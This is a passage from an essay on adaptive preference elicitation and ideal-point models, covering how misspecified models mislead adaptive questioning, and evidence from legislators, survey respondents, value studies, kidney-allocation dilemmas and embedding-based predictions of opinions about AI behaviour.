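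This doesn't quite match the reason Nadagouda and colleagues give, that very different options lack common ground. If one option is exactly at the rater's ideal point, she picks it 97% of the time, however far away the other is. She becomes unreliable only when both options are far from what she wants, by similar proportions. This seems plausible too. Someone who wants a 200-word answer may have no settled preference between a one-word answer and a 3,000-word one, but she would easily choose 200 words over either.

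With this model, the most informative question has its midpoint at the current estimate of the ideal point, and its options are a moderate distance apart along the most uncertain direction. This midpoint and direction agree with the mean-cut rule and GaussSearch. As a rough guide, the distance from the estimate to each option should be the square root of the posterior's total variance, which on a line is one standard deviation. In the worked example, the posterior's mean and standard deviation were both 0.92, so the next two options should be at about 0 and 1.8. As the posterior narrows, the options move closer together.

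A questioner who can write new options can use this pair directly. If the list of options is fixed, Nadagouda and colleagues look for a listed pair that closely matches the best pair as a whole, because replacing each option separately with its nearest listed one can tilt the boundary or move it away from the estimate. They first filter the list with a quick test, then calculate the information gain only for the pairs that remain.

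They began with simulated raters who followed the new response model. In four dimensions, the method beat GaussSearch when the noise was substantial and did about as well when there was almost none. As they acknowledge, GaussSearch was not designed for this model, so the comparison favours their own method. In ten dimensions with only 100 options, choosing from the nearest neighbours stopped helping after a while, but their filtered search did as well as checking every pair, in less time. Each of these results is an average over only five simulated raters.

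Another test used the method to tune three settings that control how a simulated robot follows a path. A program acted as the rater and usually preferred the run that stayed closer to the path. The method did best in every scenario, sometimes tied with checking a pool of candidates. This test was harder than the first because the program did not choose by distance from an ideal point, but it still did not involve a human rater.

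The test with human preferences used summaries of Reddit posts. The main results are for one randomly chosen person, who had already compared 1,874 pairs of summaries. An appendix reports results for two more people, who had made 1,010 and 837 comparisons. A language model supplied coordinates for the summaries, which the researchers reduced from 512 dimensions to 128. The filtered search predicted each person's choices about as well as a method that calculated the information gain for every pair, and it picked questions much faster.

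This saves computing time, which is separate from the number of questions needed. In 128 dimensions, the lower limit that Canal and colleagues proved for the typical error halves only once every 128 answers, so no method could locate a general ideal point with a few dozen questions. The researchers also could not control how far apart the summaries were, because they could choose only from pairs that these people had already judged. To test whether raters are less reliable about distant pairs, someone could ask them the same questions twice, some time apart, and check whether they reverse their answers more often when both options are far from their estimated ideal points.

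## What adaptive questioning loses when the model is wrong

An adaptive questioner asks fewer questions by deducing most of the answers. With 100 options on a line, binary search asks about at most 14 of the 4,950 comparisons and deduces the rest. If the rater has no ideal point on the map, many of these deductions can be wrong, and the rater's answers won't reveal it. Like Jamieson and Nowak's basic algorithm, binary search asks about a pair only when the model still allows both answers, so no answer can contradict the model.

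### A rater with no place on the line

Suppose the options A, B, C and D, again at 0, 2, 3 and 7, are answers of increasing length. A rater wants either a full treatment or as little as possible, and ranks them DABC. No point on the line produces this ranking, because anyone closer to D than to C is to the right of 5, and so is closer to C than to A.

The questioner first asks her to compare A and D, whose midpoint is 3.5, and she picks D. She then picks D over B and D over C. Only ideal points above 5 remain, so the questioner concludes that her ranking is DCBA. Her answers were all truthful and fitted the model, but this ranking is wrong on three of the six pairs, AB, AC and BC, which are the three the questioner never asked about.

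The result also depends on where the search starts. When we used these options before, the first question was about B and C. If the questioner starts there with this rater, the answers are B over C, then A over C, then A over B, which lead to ABCD, the reverse of DCBA. That ranking also gets three pairs wrong. None of the seven rankings the line allows gets fewer wrong, so the questioner found one of the best-fitting rankings in both cases, but it missed the evidence that even these fit the rater poorly.

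Using a posterior doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the questioner asks about all six pairs and uses the logistic response model from the last section, with constant *k* = 0.5 and no prior preference for any position. The most likely ideal point is then about 4.5, on the border between two rankings, one of which gets four of the rater's six pairs wrong and the other five. The questioner would attribute the bad fit to carelessness, although the rater made no mistakes.

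Adaptive search can also return a ranking much less accurate than the best one the model allows. Conitzer imagines eight candidates numbered from left to right and a very left-wing voter who is friends with candidate 5. Her ranking is 1, 2, 3, 5, 4, 6, 7, 8, which is one swap away from single-peaked. When first asked to compare candidates 4 and 5, she picks her friend, so the search classifies her as a right-wing voter. After six more questions, it returns the ranking 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, 6, 7, 8, which has nine of the 28 pairs wrong. The left-to-right order, which the model allows, has only one wrong.

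Conitzer suggests checking the deduced ranking by asking about every pair of neighbours in it, and sorting the options in the ordinary way if any answer is unexpected. With 100 options on a line, the check takes up to 99 questions on top of the 14 for binary search. If one rater in ten fails the check, the average is at most about 170 questions per rater, which is well below the 573 that sorting may need but twelve times as many as binary search alone. In the plane, we saw that about four questions are usually enough to confirm a correct guess at a ranking of 100 options, but only if the model is right. Otherwise any two neighbours could be the wrong way round, and confirming the ranking takes all 99 questions.

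### Simulated raters who break the assumptions

How much this matters depends on how far real raters depart from the model. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, simulated several kinds of departure. They were concerned with questions such as which of two patients should get a kidney, where people may change their minds while answering.

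Each simulated rater had a random weight between −1 and 1 for each of 3 to 15 features, and preferred the option with the higher weighted sum. This is a vector model, not an ideal-point model. Each rater answered between 5 and 50 paired comparisons, and the researchers tested the fitted weights on 1,000 new pairs, averaging the results over 50 raters. They compared two adaptive methods with choosing pairs at random. One, which they call version-space learning, chose the pair closest to a tie under the current weights. The other, a Bayesian method, chose the pair that maximised information gain.

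Both adaptive methods beat random questions in every case when the raters met all the assumptions. The table shows the results when raters violated at least one assumption.

| Departure from the model | Adaptive questions still ahead | Advantage gone |
|---|---|---|
| Rater changes her weights once | 5 features: Bayesian method ahead again within 10 to 20 questions, especially after an early change | 10 features, change at question 20 or 30: often level with random questions or behind them |
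| Rater follows if–then rules | Many features: Bayesian method slightly ahead after 30 questions | Few features: level or behind |
| Importance of one feature depends on another | Few such interactions | Many such interactions |
| Rater uses features missing from the data | Few missing | Many missing |
| Noise in each response | Bayesian method, even with a lot of noise | Version-space method with a lot of noise |
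| Noise in the weights themselves | Only with little noise | Almost every noise level tested |

Adaptive questioning lost most clearly when raters changed their minds late. It uses the early answers both to estimate the weights and to choose later questions, so outdated answers do more damage. The size of the change also mattered. When raters went from using all the features to only their four most important ones, both adaptive methods recovered and beat random questions.

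The last two rows differ in where the noise enters. In the first, the rater works out which option is better and then a random error shifts the result. In the second, her weights vary slightly at random from question to question, much like a wandering ideal point. Keswani and colleagues conclude that the source of the noise matters, but they did not put the two kinds on the same scale. If the features are spread evenly over their range of 1 to 10, the same noise setting disturbs a comparison about four times as much in the second row as in the first, so part of the contrast between the rows may be due to the amount of noise.

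In most of these cases, the adaptive methods tied with random questions, which also became less accurate. A wrong model therefore reduces accuracy however the questions are chosen, and adaptive questioning mainly loses its advantage over random questioning. I expect similar behaviour from an ideal-point model with a known map, because it also turns each answer into a linear inequality, but these simulations did not test that.

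### Tests outside these simulations

Adaptive questions can still help when people break several assumptions at once, as real people presumably do. Johnston, Blessenohl and colleagues (2023), in *Deploying a Robust Active Preference Elicitation Algorithm on MTurk*, asked 193 people to compare policies for allocating critical-care beds during the COVID-19 pandemic. Participants saw each policy's outcomes, such as life-years saved and survival rates by age. Everyone answered ten adaptive and ten random questions, with unrelated puzzles in between. The computer then recommended one policy based on each set of answers, and the participant chose between the two. Of the 155 who had a preference, 94 chose the policy based on the adaptive questions and 61 chose the other.

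The adaptive method assumed a weighted sum of features, as Keswani and colleagues did, but allowed for some inconsistency. This study is the best evidence here for adaptive questions, because nobody constructed the participants' preferences to fit the model. But the evidence concerns only the top recommendation, and a method can find a policy that someone likes while putting many of the others in the wrong order.

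Other comparisons have had mixed results. In *Adaptively Learning the Crowd Kernel* (2011), which used people's judgements of similarity between pictures, random questions needed about 60% more answers than adaptive ones to reach some levels of performance. In the simulations of *MORAL* (2022), adaptive questions did slightly better than random ones even when 30% of the answers to the adaptive questions were random and the answers to the random questions had no noise. But *Uncertainty Estimates for Ordinal Embeddings* (2019) reports that elaborate ways of choosing similarity questions often did not do significantly better than random choice. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) compared five ways of learning a reward model, and adaptive questions clearly helped three of them.

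Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) also cast doubt on adaptive selection in the training of language models. In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, they found that choosing pairs of answers adaptively gave almost no gain in win rate over choosing them at random, although each round took about 20 times as long. They tested one adaptive method on models with at most 7 billion parameters, and AI judges supplied the preferences. Their explanation is that random pairs of a modern model's answers are already informative. That explanation has little to do with whether the preference model is wrong.

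### Why the answers are an unfair sample

When questions are chosen adaptively, checking a model's fit to the answers so far can make a wrong model look right or a right model look wrong. Jamieson and Nowak's basic algorithm always ends with a ranking that agrees with every answer, even for the DABC rater. A questioner that maximises information gain prefers pairs whose answers are hard to predict, so its predictions may be right only about half the time even if the model is perfect. Neither figure is much evidence of how well the model predicts answers to the pairs that weren't asked about.

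When the model is wrong, the choice of questions can also make the estimate itself worse. Suppose the truth is *y* = *x*² for *x* between 0 and 6, and a researcher fits a straight line. If the truth were a line, the two ends would be the most informative places to measure. Measuring there gives the line *y* = 6*x*, which fits both measurements perfectly, so more measurements at the ends would never reveal that it is 9 too high in the middle. Its average squared error over the whole range is 43.2. Measurements at many random places would lead to the best possible line, *y* = 6*x* − 6, which has an average squared error of 7.2.

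Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2025), in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, split this kind of error into three parts. If *f* is the truth, *f̄* the best function the model allows and *f̂* the estimate, then

$$\overline{(\hat f-f)^2}=\overline{(\bar f-f)^2}+\overline{(\hat f-\bar f)^2}+2\,\overline{(\bar f-f)(\hat f-\bar f)},$$

where the long bars stand for averages over the cases we want to predict. In the example, the first part is 7.2, and no amount of data can reduce it. The second is 36, the price of measuring only at the ends. The third is zero for straight lines, but in other models it can be positive or negative, depending on whether the two errors reinforce or offset each other.

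*Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias* (Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2022) reports the same problem in simulated preferences. Each question offered a simulated rater a choice between no change and one of 200 gambles. The adaptive method assumed expected utility theory, the classical account of choice under risk. When the raters followed that theory, adaptive questions reached the best predictions sooner than random ones. When the raters instead followed cumulative prospect theory, which describes real choices better, adaptive questions gave systematically worse predictions than random ones over 100 questions. The disadvantage was generally larger for raters farther from the assumed model.

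### Checks, and what they cost

The most direct check is to mix in pairs chosen at random, keep their answers out of the estimate and count how many the model predicts correctly. For the DABC rater, two random pairs out of the six would reveal the error 80% of the time. With 100 options, if the deduced ranking is wrong on 20% of pairs, ten random pairs would include at least one wrong pair 89% of the time. Estimating the share of wrong pairs takes more answers. At that error rate, 20 test pairs give a standard error of 9 percentage points, and 100 give 4. Testing the model thoroughly for one rater could take longer than finding her ideal point, but ten test pairs from each of 100 raters are enough to test it for the group.

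Researchers have used random held-out questions to check adaptive methods for years. Johnston and colleagues describe one such study, in which 330 people chose laptop bags. In *Measuring Human-perceived Similarity in Heterogeneous Collections* (2018), each batch of twelve questions contained five adaptive questions, five random test questions and two questions to catch careless workers. Batches without the test had ten adaptive questions, so the test replaced half of them. The researchers also left out test questions that people answered with "neither", which probably made the test easier.

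Old data often can't replace new test answers. Jamieson, Jain and colleagues (2015) point out in *NEXT* that comparing adaptive methods on real tasks requires collecting new answers adaptively, because each method asks different questions. Collecting test answers sacrifices less than it seems to, since the questioner can add them to the estimate after scoring them. If the model is badly wrong, they may be as useful as the adaptive answers they replaced.

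A failed prediction may also be the rater's mistake. Repeating some pairs later in the session helps to distinguish her mistakes from a fault in the model. If she errs independently with probability *e*, her two answers to the same pair differ with probability 2*e*(1 − *e*). So someone who reverses 18% of her answers is wrong about 10% of the time, and a perfect model would mispredict about 10% of her held-out answers. If the fitted model mispredicts 30%, her inconsistency can't be the whole explanation. However, this test doesn't detect errors she makes consistently, and the estimate of her ideal point may simply need more questions. Repeated questions could have helped to show how much of the error in the audio-signal experiment came from inconsistent listeners.

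Keswani and colleagues cite a kidney-allocation study in which people departed from their usual answer 10–18% of the time on certain repeated pairs. Repeats are worth including to measure this inconsistency, but they are a poor way to improve the map. *Comparison-Based Framework for Psychophysics* compared asking 2,000 similarity questions several times each with collecting the same number of answers to new random questions. When answers were noisier, the new questions led to better predictions. In a session of 40 questions, ten held-out pairs and six repeats would leave 24 for finding the ideal point, which is the bare minimum for ranking 100 options in the plane even with a perfectly consistent rater.

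If the model fails these tests, the questioner can try a map with more dimensions, though this requires more questions. The two maps have to be compared on held-out pairs, because an extra dimension can always fit the existing answers at least as well. The options, as well as the rater, have to move into the new dimension. If A, B, C and D stay on their line, a rater off the line ranks them exactly as a rater at the nearest point on the line would, so DABC remains impossible. In the audio-signal experiment, a third dimension barely improved the fit.

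The questioner can also keep the map and assume that answers are noisier than they seem. In their simulations with curves, Sloman and colleagues multiplied the assumed standard deviation of the noise by ten, and the disadvantage of adaptive questions disappeared. But in such a model, this change means the questioner needs about 100 times as many answers to reach the same stated precision. The improvement was almost the same when they kept the original choice of questions, so it came mainly from less confident predictions. Less confident predictions help anyone who acts on the probabilities, but they would do little to correct a ranking.

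Tang and colleagues changed how questions are chosen instead. Their rule favours questions that are informative, that resemble the cases to be predicted, and that seem likely to make the errors offset each other. They did not test it on preferences, but it beat both random and ordinary adaptive questions in simulations of curve fitting, finding the source of a sound and timing blood samples. In the sound and blood-sampling simulations, its questions were less representative than those of any other method, so representative sampling can't fully explain its success.

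The questioner can also allow for more kinds of rater. Keswani and colleagues suggest combining weighted sums with if–then rules, or giving less weight to early answers if raters are likely to change their minds. They have not tested these proposals, and the second discards some of the information in the rater's early answers. A later paper, *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (2025), describes a method that learns how each person processes the features before combining them, and reports high accuracy on real kidney-allocation choices. Its simulations used 1,000 comparisons per rater, which would take a person almost 17 hours at one minute each.

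## Whether political and moral attitudes fit ideal-point models

Researchers have studied political opinions and personal values for much longer than they have studied opinions about AI, so these are good places to check whether real people have ideal points. Finding a whole ranking with a few questions works only if four things are true:

- **Shared map:** raters agree on where the options lie.
- **One peak:** each rater likes options less and less as they get farther from a single best point.
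- **Few dimensions:** a small number of coordinates accounts for most of what raters want.
- **Stable point:** a rater's ideal point stays put from one question to the next.

For ordinary citizens, the evidence best supports the assumption that each person has a stable ideal point, although single answers are noisy. It least supports the assumption that a few dimensions can describe people's attitudes. The assumption that preferences have a single peak is harder to judge, because most of the data fit equally well if people only prefer a direction.

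### Legislators

A *roll call* is a vote in which the clerk records each legislator's choice. It is a paired comparison between a bill and the status quo, so a parliament's records contain thousands of comparisons by the same few hundred raters. In the 1980s, the political scientists Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal wrote NOMINATE, a program that unfolds the votes of the US Congress by searching for positions at which legislators usually vote for the closer outcome. Henry and Mourifié (2011), in *Euclidean Revealed Preferences*, call its two-dimensional map a staple of research on voting. Researchers usually interpret the first axis as economic conservatism and the second as social issues.

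In their 1997 book *Congress*, Poole and Rosenthal reported that one dimension correctly classified about 83% of individual votes over two centuries, and that adding a second raised this to about 85%. Guessing that everyone votes with the winning side is right about two thirds of the time, so one dimension removes roughly half of the errors from that guess, a fit that few other results in this field match.

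The fit does not show that legislators have a best amount of anything. Joshua Clinton, Simon Jackman and Douglas Rivers published a widely used alternative to NOMINATE in 2004. Suppose a legislator is at *x*, a yes vote leads to an outcome at *y*, and a no vote leads to one at *n*. If utility is minus the squared distance plus a normally distributed error, the squares of *x* cancel as before, and

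$$P(\text{yes})=\Phi(\beta x-\alpha),\qquad \beta=\frac{2(y-n)}{\sigma},\qquad \alpha=\frac{y^2-n^2}{\sigma},$$

where *σ* is the size of the error and Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *z*. The votes determine *β* and *α*, whose ratio gives the midpoint between the two outcomes, but they don't determine the outcomes themselves. As *x* increases, the probability of a yes vote only rises or only falls. A model in which legislators simply want policy as far to the left or right as possible leads to the same formula.

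Party discipline is a further problem. If 60 members of a parliament always obey one leader and the other 40 always obey another, one dimension predicts every vote, whatever the members privately believe, and a member's position on it shows only her party. In the data that Henry and Mourifié used, Democratic and Republican candidates were clearly separated on the first axis and hard to tell apart on the second. We would expect this if the parties enforce discipline, but also if members of the two parties sincerely disagree with each other.

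Leaders also control the agenda. If they block votes on bills that would split their own party, the voting records contain little evidence of any dimension on which the party disagrees. Adaptive questions cause a similar problem, because the answers are an unrepresentative sample of all those the rater could have given.

A survey avoids both problems to some extent, because researchers choose the questions and no vote depends on the answers. *Decomposing Public Opinion Variation into Ideology, Idiosyncrasy, and Instability* (Lauderdale, Hanretty and Vivyan, 2018) analysed a survey that asked American state legislators and ordinary citizens the same policy questions. One dimension accounted for 55% of the variation among legislators and 15% among citizens. Legislators' opinions therefore seem to fit a single dimension better than citizens' do, even when they aren't voting, although some legislators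 may have answered with their party's position. A method that works for legislators may not work for the public.

### Ordinary citizens

Lauderdale and colleagues could take their analysis of citizens further because the political scientist David Broockman had asked some of them the same questions twice. In January 2014, 1,137 people answered 13 questions on subjects such as taxes, immigration and gun control, and 513 of them answered again in late February. Each question offered a range of policies from left to right, with the status quo in the middle.

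The researchers wrote person *i*'s leaning on issue *j* in survey *t* as

$$Y_{ijt}=\beta_j\theta_i+\nu_{ij}+\varepsilon_{ijt}.$$

Here *θ<sub>i</sub>* is the person's position on a dimension that all the issues share, and *β<sub>j</sub>* measures how strongly issue *j* depends on it. The term *ν<sub>ij</sub>* is a stable personal view that the person's other opinions don't predict. For example, someone might be conservative on everything except marijuana. The last term, *ε<sub>ijt</sub>*, is whatever changed between the two surveys.

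On average, the common dimension accounted for 14% of the variation, stable personal views for 42% and instability for 45% (the total exceeds 100% because of rounding). Adding a second common dimension raised the common share to 24% and left instability unchanged, so the two dimensions together still left more than half of the stable variation unexplained.

We can convert these shares into predictions. If a known part of someone's views accounts for a share *s* of the variation, and everything is normally distributed as the model assumes, then it predicts which side of the median her answer is on with probability

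$$\frac12+\frac{\arcsin\sqrt{s}}{\pi}.$$

| What we know exactly | Share of variation | Correct side of the median |
|---|---|---|
| A citizen's position on one dimension | 14% | 62% |
| A citizen's position on two dimensions | 24% | 66% |
| All of a citizen's stable views | 55% | 77% |
| A state legislator's position on one dimension | 55% | 77% |

Guessing a citizen's view on an issue would be right 50% of the time. Even a perfect estimate of the citizen's position on two dimensions improves on this by only 16 percentage points. To do much better, we have to ask about the issue itself.

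Citizens may still have ideal points. Someone with a definite favourite policy on each of the 13 issues would have an ideal point in 13 dimensions, but finding it would take many more questions than finding one in a single dimension. Canal and colleagues proved that the typical error can halve at most once per answer in one dimension, and once every 13 answers in 13 dimensions. A short adaptive questionnaire is therefore more promising for options that differ on a single issue than for a mixture of policies.

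The results are also evidence against a single map shared by all respondents. Lauderdale and colleagues split the sample in half by political knowledge and estimated a separate common dimension for each half. Opinions on guns and unions were the best predictors of other opinions in the less knowledgeable half, but among the worst in the more knowledgeable half. The common dimension accounted for 12% of the variation in the less knowledgeable half and 23% in the more knowledgeable half. Researchers who tested their map only on well-informed volunteers would overestimate how well it works for everyone else.

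When the researchers merged all the answers on each side of the status quo, the common share rose from 14% to 20%, and the whole increase came from a drop in instability. People were apparently more consistent about which way policy should move than about how far. Unlike a model with only preferred directions, an ideal-point model requires information about how far.

British evidence supports the same conclusion about dimensions. *Idiosyncratic Issue Opinion and Political Choice* (2026), a book based on repeated surveys of the same people, finds that meaningful but idiosyncratic opinions are widespread and affect how people vote. In *A Choice-Based Measure of Issue Importance in the Electorate*, Lauderdale, Hanretty and Vivyan (2020) had British voters trade off departures from their preferred positions on 34 issues. Voters cared a good deal about some issues that politicians were not debating,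 such as the death penalty, so a map built from arguments between parties would leave out issues that matter to voters.

### What averaging can recover

Freeze and Montgomery (2015), in *Static Stability and Evolving Constraint*, argue that researchers have overstated how unstable and incoherent public opinion is. Christopher Achen had made a version of this argument in 1975, saying that survey questions measure opinions crudely. A person with a fixed opinion may still waver between two answers if neither matches it. Averaging over many questions should then cancel most of the errors. Stephen Ansolabehere, Jonathan Rodden and James Snyder reported in 2008 that such averages are much more stable than single answers.

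Given the shares above, a person's leanings on a typical issue have a correlation of about 0.55 between the two surveys. If all 13 issues had the average shares, each person's average leaning across them would have a correlation of about 0.83. Lauderdale and colleagues also allowed people's positions on the common dimension to move between the surveys, and found very little sign that they did. The assumption of a stable point therefore has the best support of the four, at least over six weeks.

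But averaging recovers only the position on the common dimension. Even if we knew this position perfectly, as in the table, we would predict only 62% of answers correctly. Averaging cancels personal views on single issues along with the errors, so this defence supports the claim that ideal points are stable, but not the claim that a few dimensions can describe a rater's attitudes. This matters more to someone who wants a rater's full ranking than to someone who only wants to know whether she leans left or right.

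Some researchers think unstable answers reflect more than measurement error. John Zaller and Stanley Feldman argued in 1992 that people answer survey questions from whatever considerations come to mind. This resembles the wandering ideal point, where a rater answers truthfully each time but from a slightly different position. Two surveys aren't enough to distinguish this from careless answers or real changes of opinion. A third would help identify real changes, because if opinions really are changing, answers from consecutive surveys should be more alike than answers from the first and last.

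### Votes that no ideal point explains

An American who votes for a president, a senator and a representative on the same day makes three paired comparisons. As we saw, at least one of the eight patterns these votes can form is inconsistent with always choosing the nearer candidate on a two-dimensional map. Henry and Mourifié looked for such patterns using candidates' positions from NOMINATE and the votes of 1,549 people from surveys of the 2000, 2004 and 2008 elections. Only 50 people, or 3.2%, had voted in a way inconsistent with choosing the nearer candidate.

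The fit is less impressive than it looks, because 1,183 of these people voted for the same party in all three races. As long as the Democrat is to the left of the Republican in each race, which was nearly always true, a voter far enough to the left or right will vote this way, so a party-line vote can't break the rule. Only the 366 people who split their votes could have broken it. There are six ways to split three votes between two parties, and one of them breaks the rule, so if these people had chosen among the six at random, about 61 would have broken it. The actual number, 50, is not clearly better than chance. It may also be too low, because Henry and Mourifié gave candidates who had never held office whichever plausible position best fit the model.

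The formal test rejected the model at the 99% level, even when voters could differ in how they weighed and combined the two axes. The model could fit the data once it included a term for *valence*, which covers qualities such as competence and charisma that voters always want more of. The smallest valence term that worked was about a fifth to a quarter of the average squared distance between opposing candidates, and it shrank from each election to the next. A large enough term would make any vote possible, so the term's size is more informative than the fit.

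The test can't show which assumption failed. Voters may have ideal points but place the candidates differently from NOMINATE's estimates, since few voters have studied roll calls. They may also care about a third dimension, or vote out of loyalty to a party. The result is good evidence against using this particular map to predict votes, but weaker evidence against voters having ideal points for policies.

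The Euclidean model also faces theoretical objections. Thorburn and colleagues note that the economist Jon Eguia has questioned what it implies about utility functions, indifference curves and separability. A utility function specifies how quickly satisfaction falls with distance. The steepness of the fall doesn't affect a ranking, because the nearest option always comes first, but it does affect how often a noisy rater picks the closer option. An indifference curve joins options that someone likes equally well. In the Euclidean model this curve has to be a circle, so the model can't represent someone who cares more about one issue than another.

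*Separability* means that what someone wants on one issue doesn't depend on what happens on another. A voter's preferences aren't separable if she wants either a carbon tax or strict limits on emissions, but thinks that having both is excessive and having neither is irresponsible. If the four combinations are at the corners of a square, her two favourites are at opposite corners. No point is closer to both of these corners than to either of the others, so the equation for rectangles that ruled out the four-rater cycle also rules out an ideal point for her. The Mahalanobis distance can represent her preferences, but the questioner must then estimate how the two features interact.

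### Basic values

General values might have a simpler structure than opinions about policy. In 1992, the psychologist Shalom Schwartz proposed that ten basic values lie around a circle in the order power, achievement, hedonism, stimulation, self-direction, universalism, benevolence, tradition, conformity, security, and back to power. Neighbouring values are easy to pursue together, while opposite ones conflict. For example, someone who avoids every risk will have few new experiences.

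Ingwer Borg, Anat Bardi and Schwartz tested this theory by unfolding people's ratings of how important each value was to them. In *Should ratings of the importance of personal values be centered?*, Borg and Bardi (2016) reanalyzed the same five samples, which included 2,261 British residents, 151 American adults and 75 Iranian students. Two dimensions had been enough in the earlier analysis, where the researchers subtracted each person's average rating. The raw ratings needed a third, which mostly reflected how highly a person rated values in general. In both analyses, the values formed a circle, largely in the predicted order.

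This is the best evidence here for a shared map, since the samples came from three countries and the researchers used three questionnaires. It also supports using only a few dimensions, at least for values this broad. Ten options on a circle allow no more rankings than the vector model does, so if people fitted the circle exactly, as few as seven answers might identify a person's whole ranking.

Rankings of options on a circle are weak evidence that people have a best amount of anything, because an ideal point and a preferred direction can produce the same ranking. Someone who ranks benevolence first may have an ideal point near it, or may want as much benevolence as possible.

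Converting ratings into distances can also make the fit look better than it is. Borg and Bardi subtracted each rating from 6, the top of the scale and the smallest constant that avoids negative distances. Had they subtracted the ratings from 100, every distance would have been between 94 and 99. A ring of values with everyone near the centre would then have fitted almost perfectly, whatever people had answered. This is another of the degenerate solutions described earlier, and Borg and Bardi warn about it in a footnote. The order of the values around the ring is more convincing than the ring itself, because the choice of constant doesn't make Schwartz's order fit better than any other.

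In a larger study, 3,272 people in Mannheim, Germany, completed two questionnaires about values. In *Do the PVQ and the IRVS scales for personal values support Schwartz's value circle …?*, Borg, Hermann and colleagues (2019) again found the circle. They conclude that most individuals fit it well, because 97% were within two standard deviations of the average misfit. But most people would be within that range even if the average misfit were large. It would be more useful to know how often the map puts two of a person's values in the right order.

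Religion fitted the circle worst, and in a separate factor analysis of one questionnaire it formed its own dimension. A questioner who relied on the circle could therefore learn a lot about a person's other values and still misjudge how much religion matters to her.

Values also change over longer periods. *The structure of intraindividual value change* (2009) found larger changes in people who had been through more life-changing events. An ideal point that is stable enough for one session may be out of date a few years later.

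### Deciding who gets a kidney

Studies of moral dilemmas have tested more directly whether people repeat their answers. In one example that Keswani and colleagues reproduce, two patients need the same kidney, and each would gain 25 years of life from it. Patient A has waited five years, works 10 hours a week and looks after three elderly dependents. Patient B has waited one year, works 30 hours a week and has no elderly dependents.

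In a 2024 study, Kyle Boerstler and colleagues asked people the same questions of this kind in ten sessions over two weeks. As mentioned earlier, 10–18% of answers to certain controversial, repeated pairs departed from the person's usual answer. If these departures are independent, two of a person's answers to the same pair will differ at most 18–30% of the time. For comparison, the correlation of 0.55 in the American policy survey implies that about 31% of people's leanings on a typical issue crossed the median within six weeks. By this rough measure, moral choices are at least as stable as political opinions, and may be somewhat more stable.

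A rater's answers can change even when their ideal point has not. Raters waver most when they are near the boundary between two options, and many people are probably near it for controversial pairs. Keswani and colleagues also note that people's first few answers to moral dilemmas can be inconsistent with one another, which may mean that they are still working out what they think. A few practice questions might reduce this inconsistency.

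It matters for an adaptive questioner which explanation is right, because independent errors tend to cancel over many questions, while a real change of mind makes all the earlier answers misleading, as in the simulations with raters who changed their weights late. One way to tell them apart is to check whether a person's reversals favour the same kind of patient. If her ideal point has moved towards patients who have waited longer, several of her close decisions should change in their favour at once. Independent errors would favour them no more often than other patients.

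We could learn little about single peaks from these dilemmas even if people's answers were perfectly stable. Most people presumably think that a patient's claim gets stronger the more years of life they would gain, with no point beyond which it weakens. A model with preferred directions seems more natural for features like this, and Keswani and colleagues used one.

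## Whether judgements about AI behaviour have this geometry

People can judge AI behaviour by saying how far they agree with a statement about how AI systems should act, or by choosing between two AI answers. Agreeing with a statement is much like answering the survey questions in the previous section. Choosing between answers is different because answers also vary in quality. Almost everyone prefers a correct, clear answer to a muddled one, and this can hide differences in what people want.

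Suppose a rater's ideal point is 3.9 on a scale of detail from 1 to 5, and she compares an answer at 3 with an answer at 4. The squared distances are 0.81 and 0.01, so she should prefer the second by 0.8. But if the first is better written, and that adds 1 to her preference for it, she picks the first. Someone using a model with no quality dimension would then conclude that her ideal point is below 3.5.

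So the four conditions for finding a ranking with few questions (a shared map, one peak, few dimensions and a stable point) could hold for statements and still be hard to detect in answers.

### Statements about how AI should act

The most direct test with statements comes from Blair and colleagues, who used 11 datasets in which 1,462 people wrote something in their own words and then rated or voted on statements. Ten of the datasets cover political subjects such as abortion, Brexit and the minimum wage. The eleventh is a survey of 100 people about how chatbots should personalise their answers.

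Blair and colleagues used a language model to turn text a person had written into coordinates, and treated those coordinates as her ideal point instead of estimating it from her choices. Their model predicts that she will prefer whichever of two statements lies closer to her text.

Standard embeddings do this badly when similarity in wording doesn't match similarity in opinion. A map built from such an embedding places opponents close together if they use the same words. In one example, a participant wrote that something should be legal because religion has no place in politics. When a few words were changed to reverse the opinion, a standard embedding placed the reversed text closer to the original than it placed a paraphrase that kept the opinion. To measure this, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite participants' texts into 875 conflict cases, each with one opposing statement in similar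 words and one agreeing statement in different words. Three widely used embeddings predicted 58–60% of people's real preferences but got only 6–27% of the conflict cases right.

One remedy is to retrain the embedding on invented conflict cases. Another is to keep the embedding fixed and use people's votes on a topic to learn a linear map from it to about 20 coordinates. Blair and colleagues tried the second with distance, as in an ideal-point model, and with an inner product, as in a vector model.

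| Method | Real preferences predicted | Conflict cases right |
|---|---|---|
| Best standard embedding | 65.2% | 48.3% |
| Same embedding, retrained | 68.6% | 80.0% |
| Learned map, distance | 77.6% | 81.1% |
| Learned map, inner product | 77.9% | 73.3% |

Distance and the inner product performed equally well on real preferences. They differ only in the quadratic term, which the inner product leaves out, so these votes are not evidence that people have an ideal amount of any quality.

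The conflict cases seem to favour ideal points, but no participant judged them. The "right" choice is whichever statement GPT-4o wrote to agree with the participant. Each case also pairs a statement on the participant's side with one on the opposite side, and both ideal-point and vector models can explain a preference for one's own side. Distinguishing the models would require statements more extreme than the participant's own view. For someone who wants chatbots to remember only a little about her, an ideal-point model predicts that she will like a total ban on memory less than her own view, while a vector model predicts that she will like it more. Blair and colleagues also suggest that the quadratic term may measure how good a statement is in general, which would improve predictions even if nobody had an ideal point.

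The results are better evidence for a shared map. The map predicted the preferences of people whose votes weren't used to learn it. Allowing the map to be nonlinear made predictions worse, by 4 percentage points on real preferences and 15 on conflict cases. Using separate maps for people's own texts and the statements didn't help either. So within a single topic, one simple map seems to work for many people. However, four of the 11 sets had at most six people in the test, and the average weights these sets the same as those with around 90.

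The evidence on dimensions is less encouraging for short questionnaires. Accuracy rose with the number of dimensions and levelled off at about 20, even for a single topic. Canal and colleagues proved that in 20 dimensions the typical error can halve at most once every 20 answers. Using people's own texts might reduce the number of answers needed. A questioner could ask a rater to write a paragraph, estimate her position from it, and use comparisons only to correct the estimate.

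### The chatbot survey

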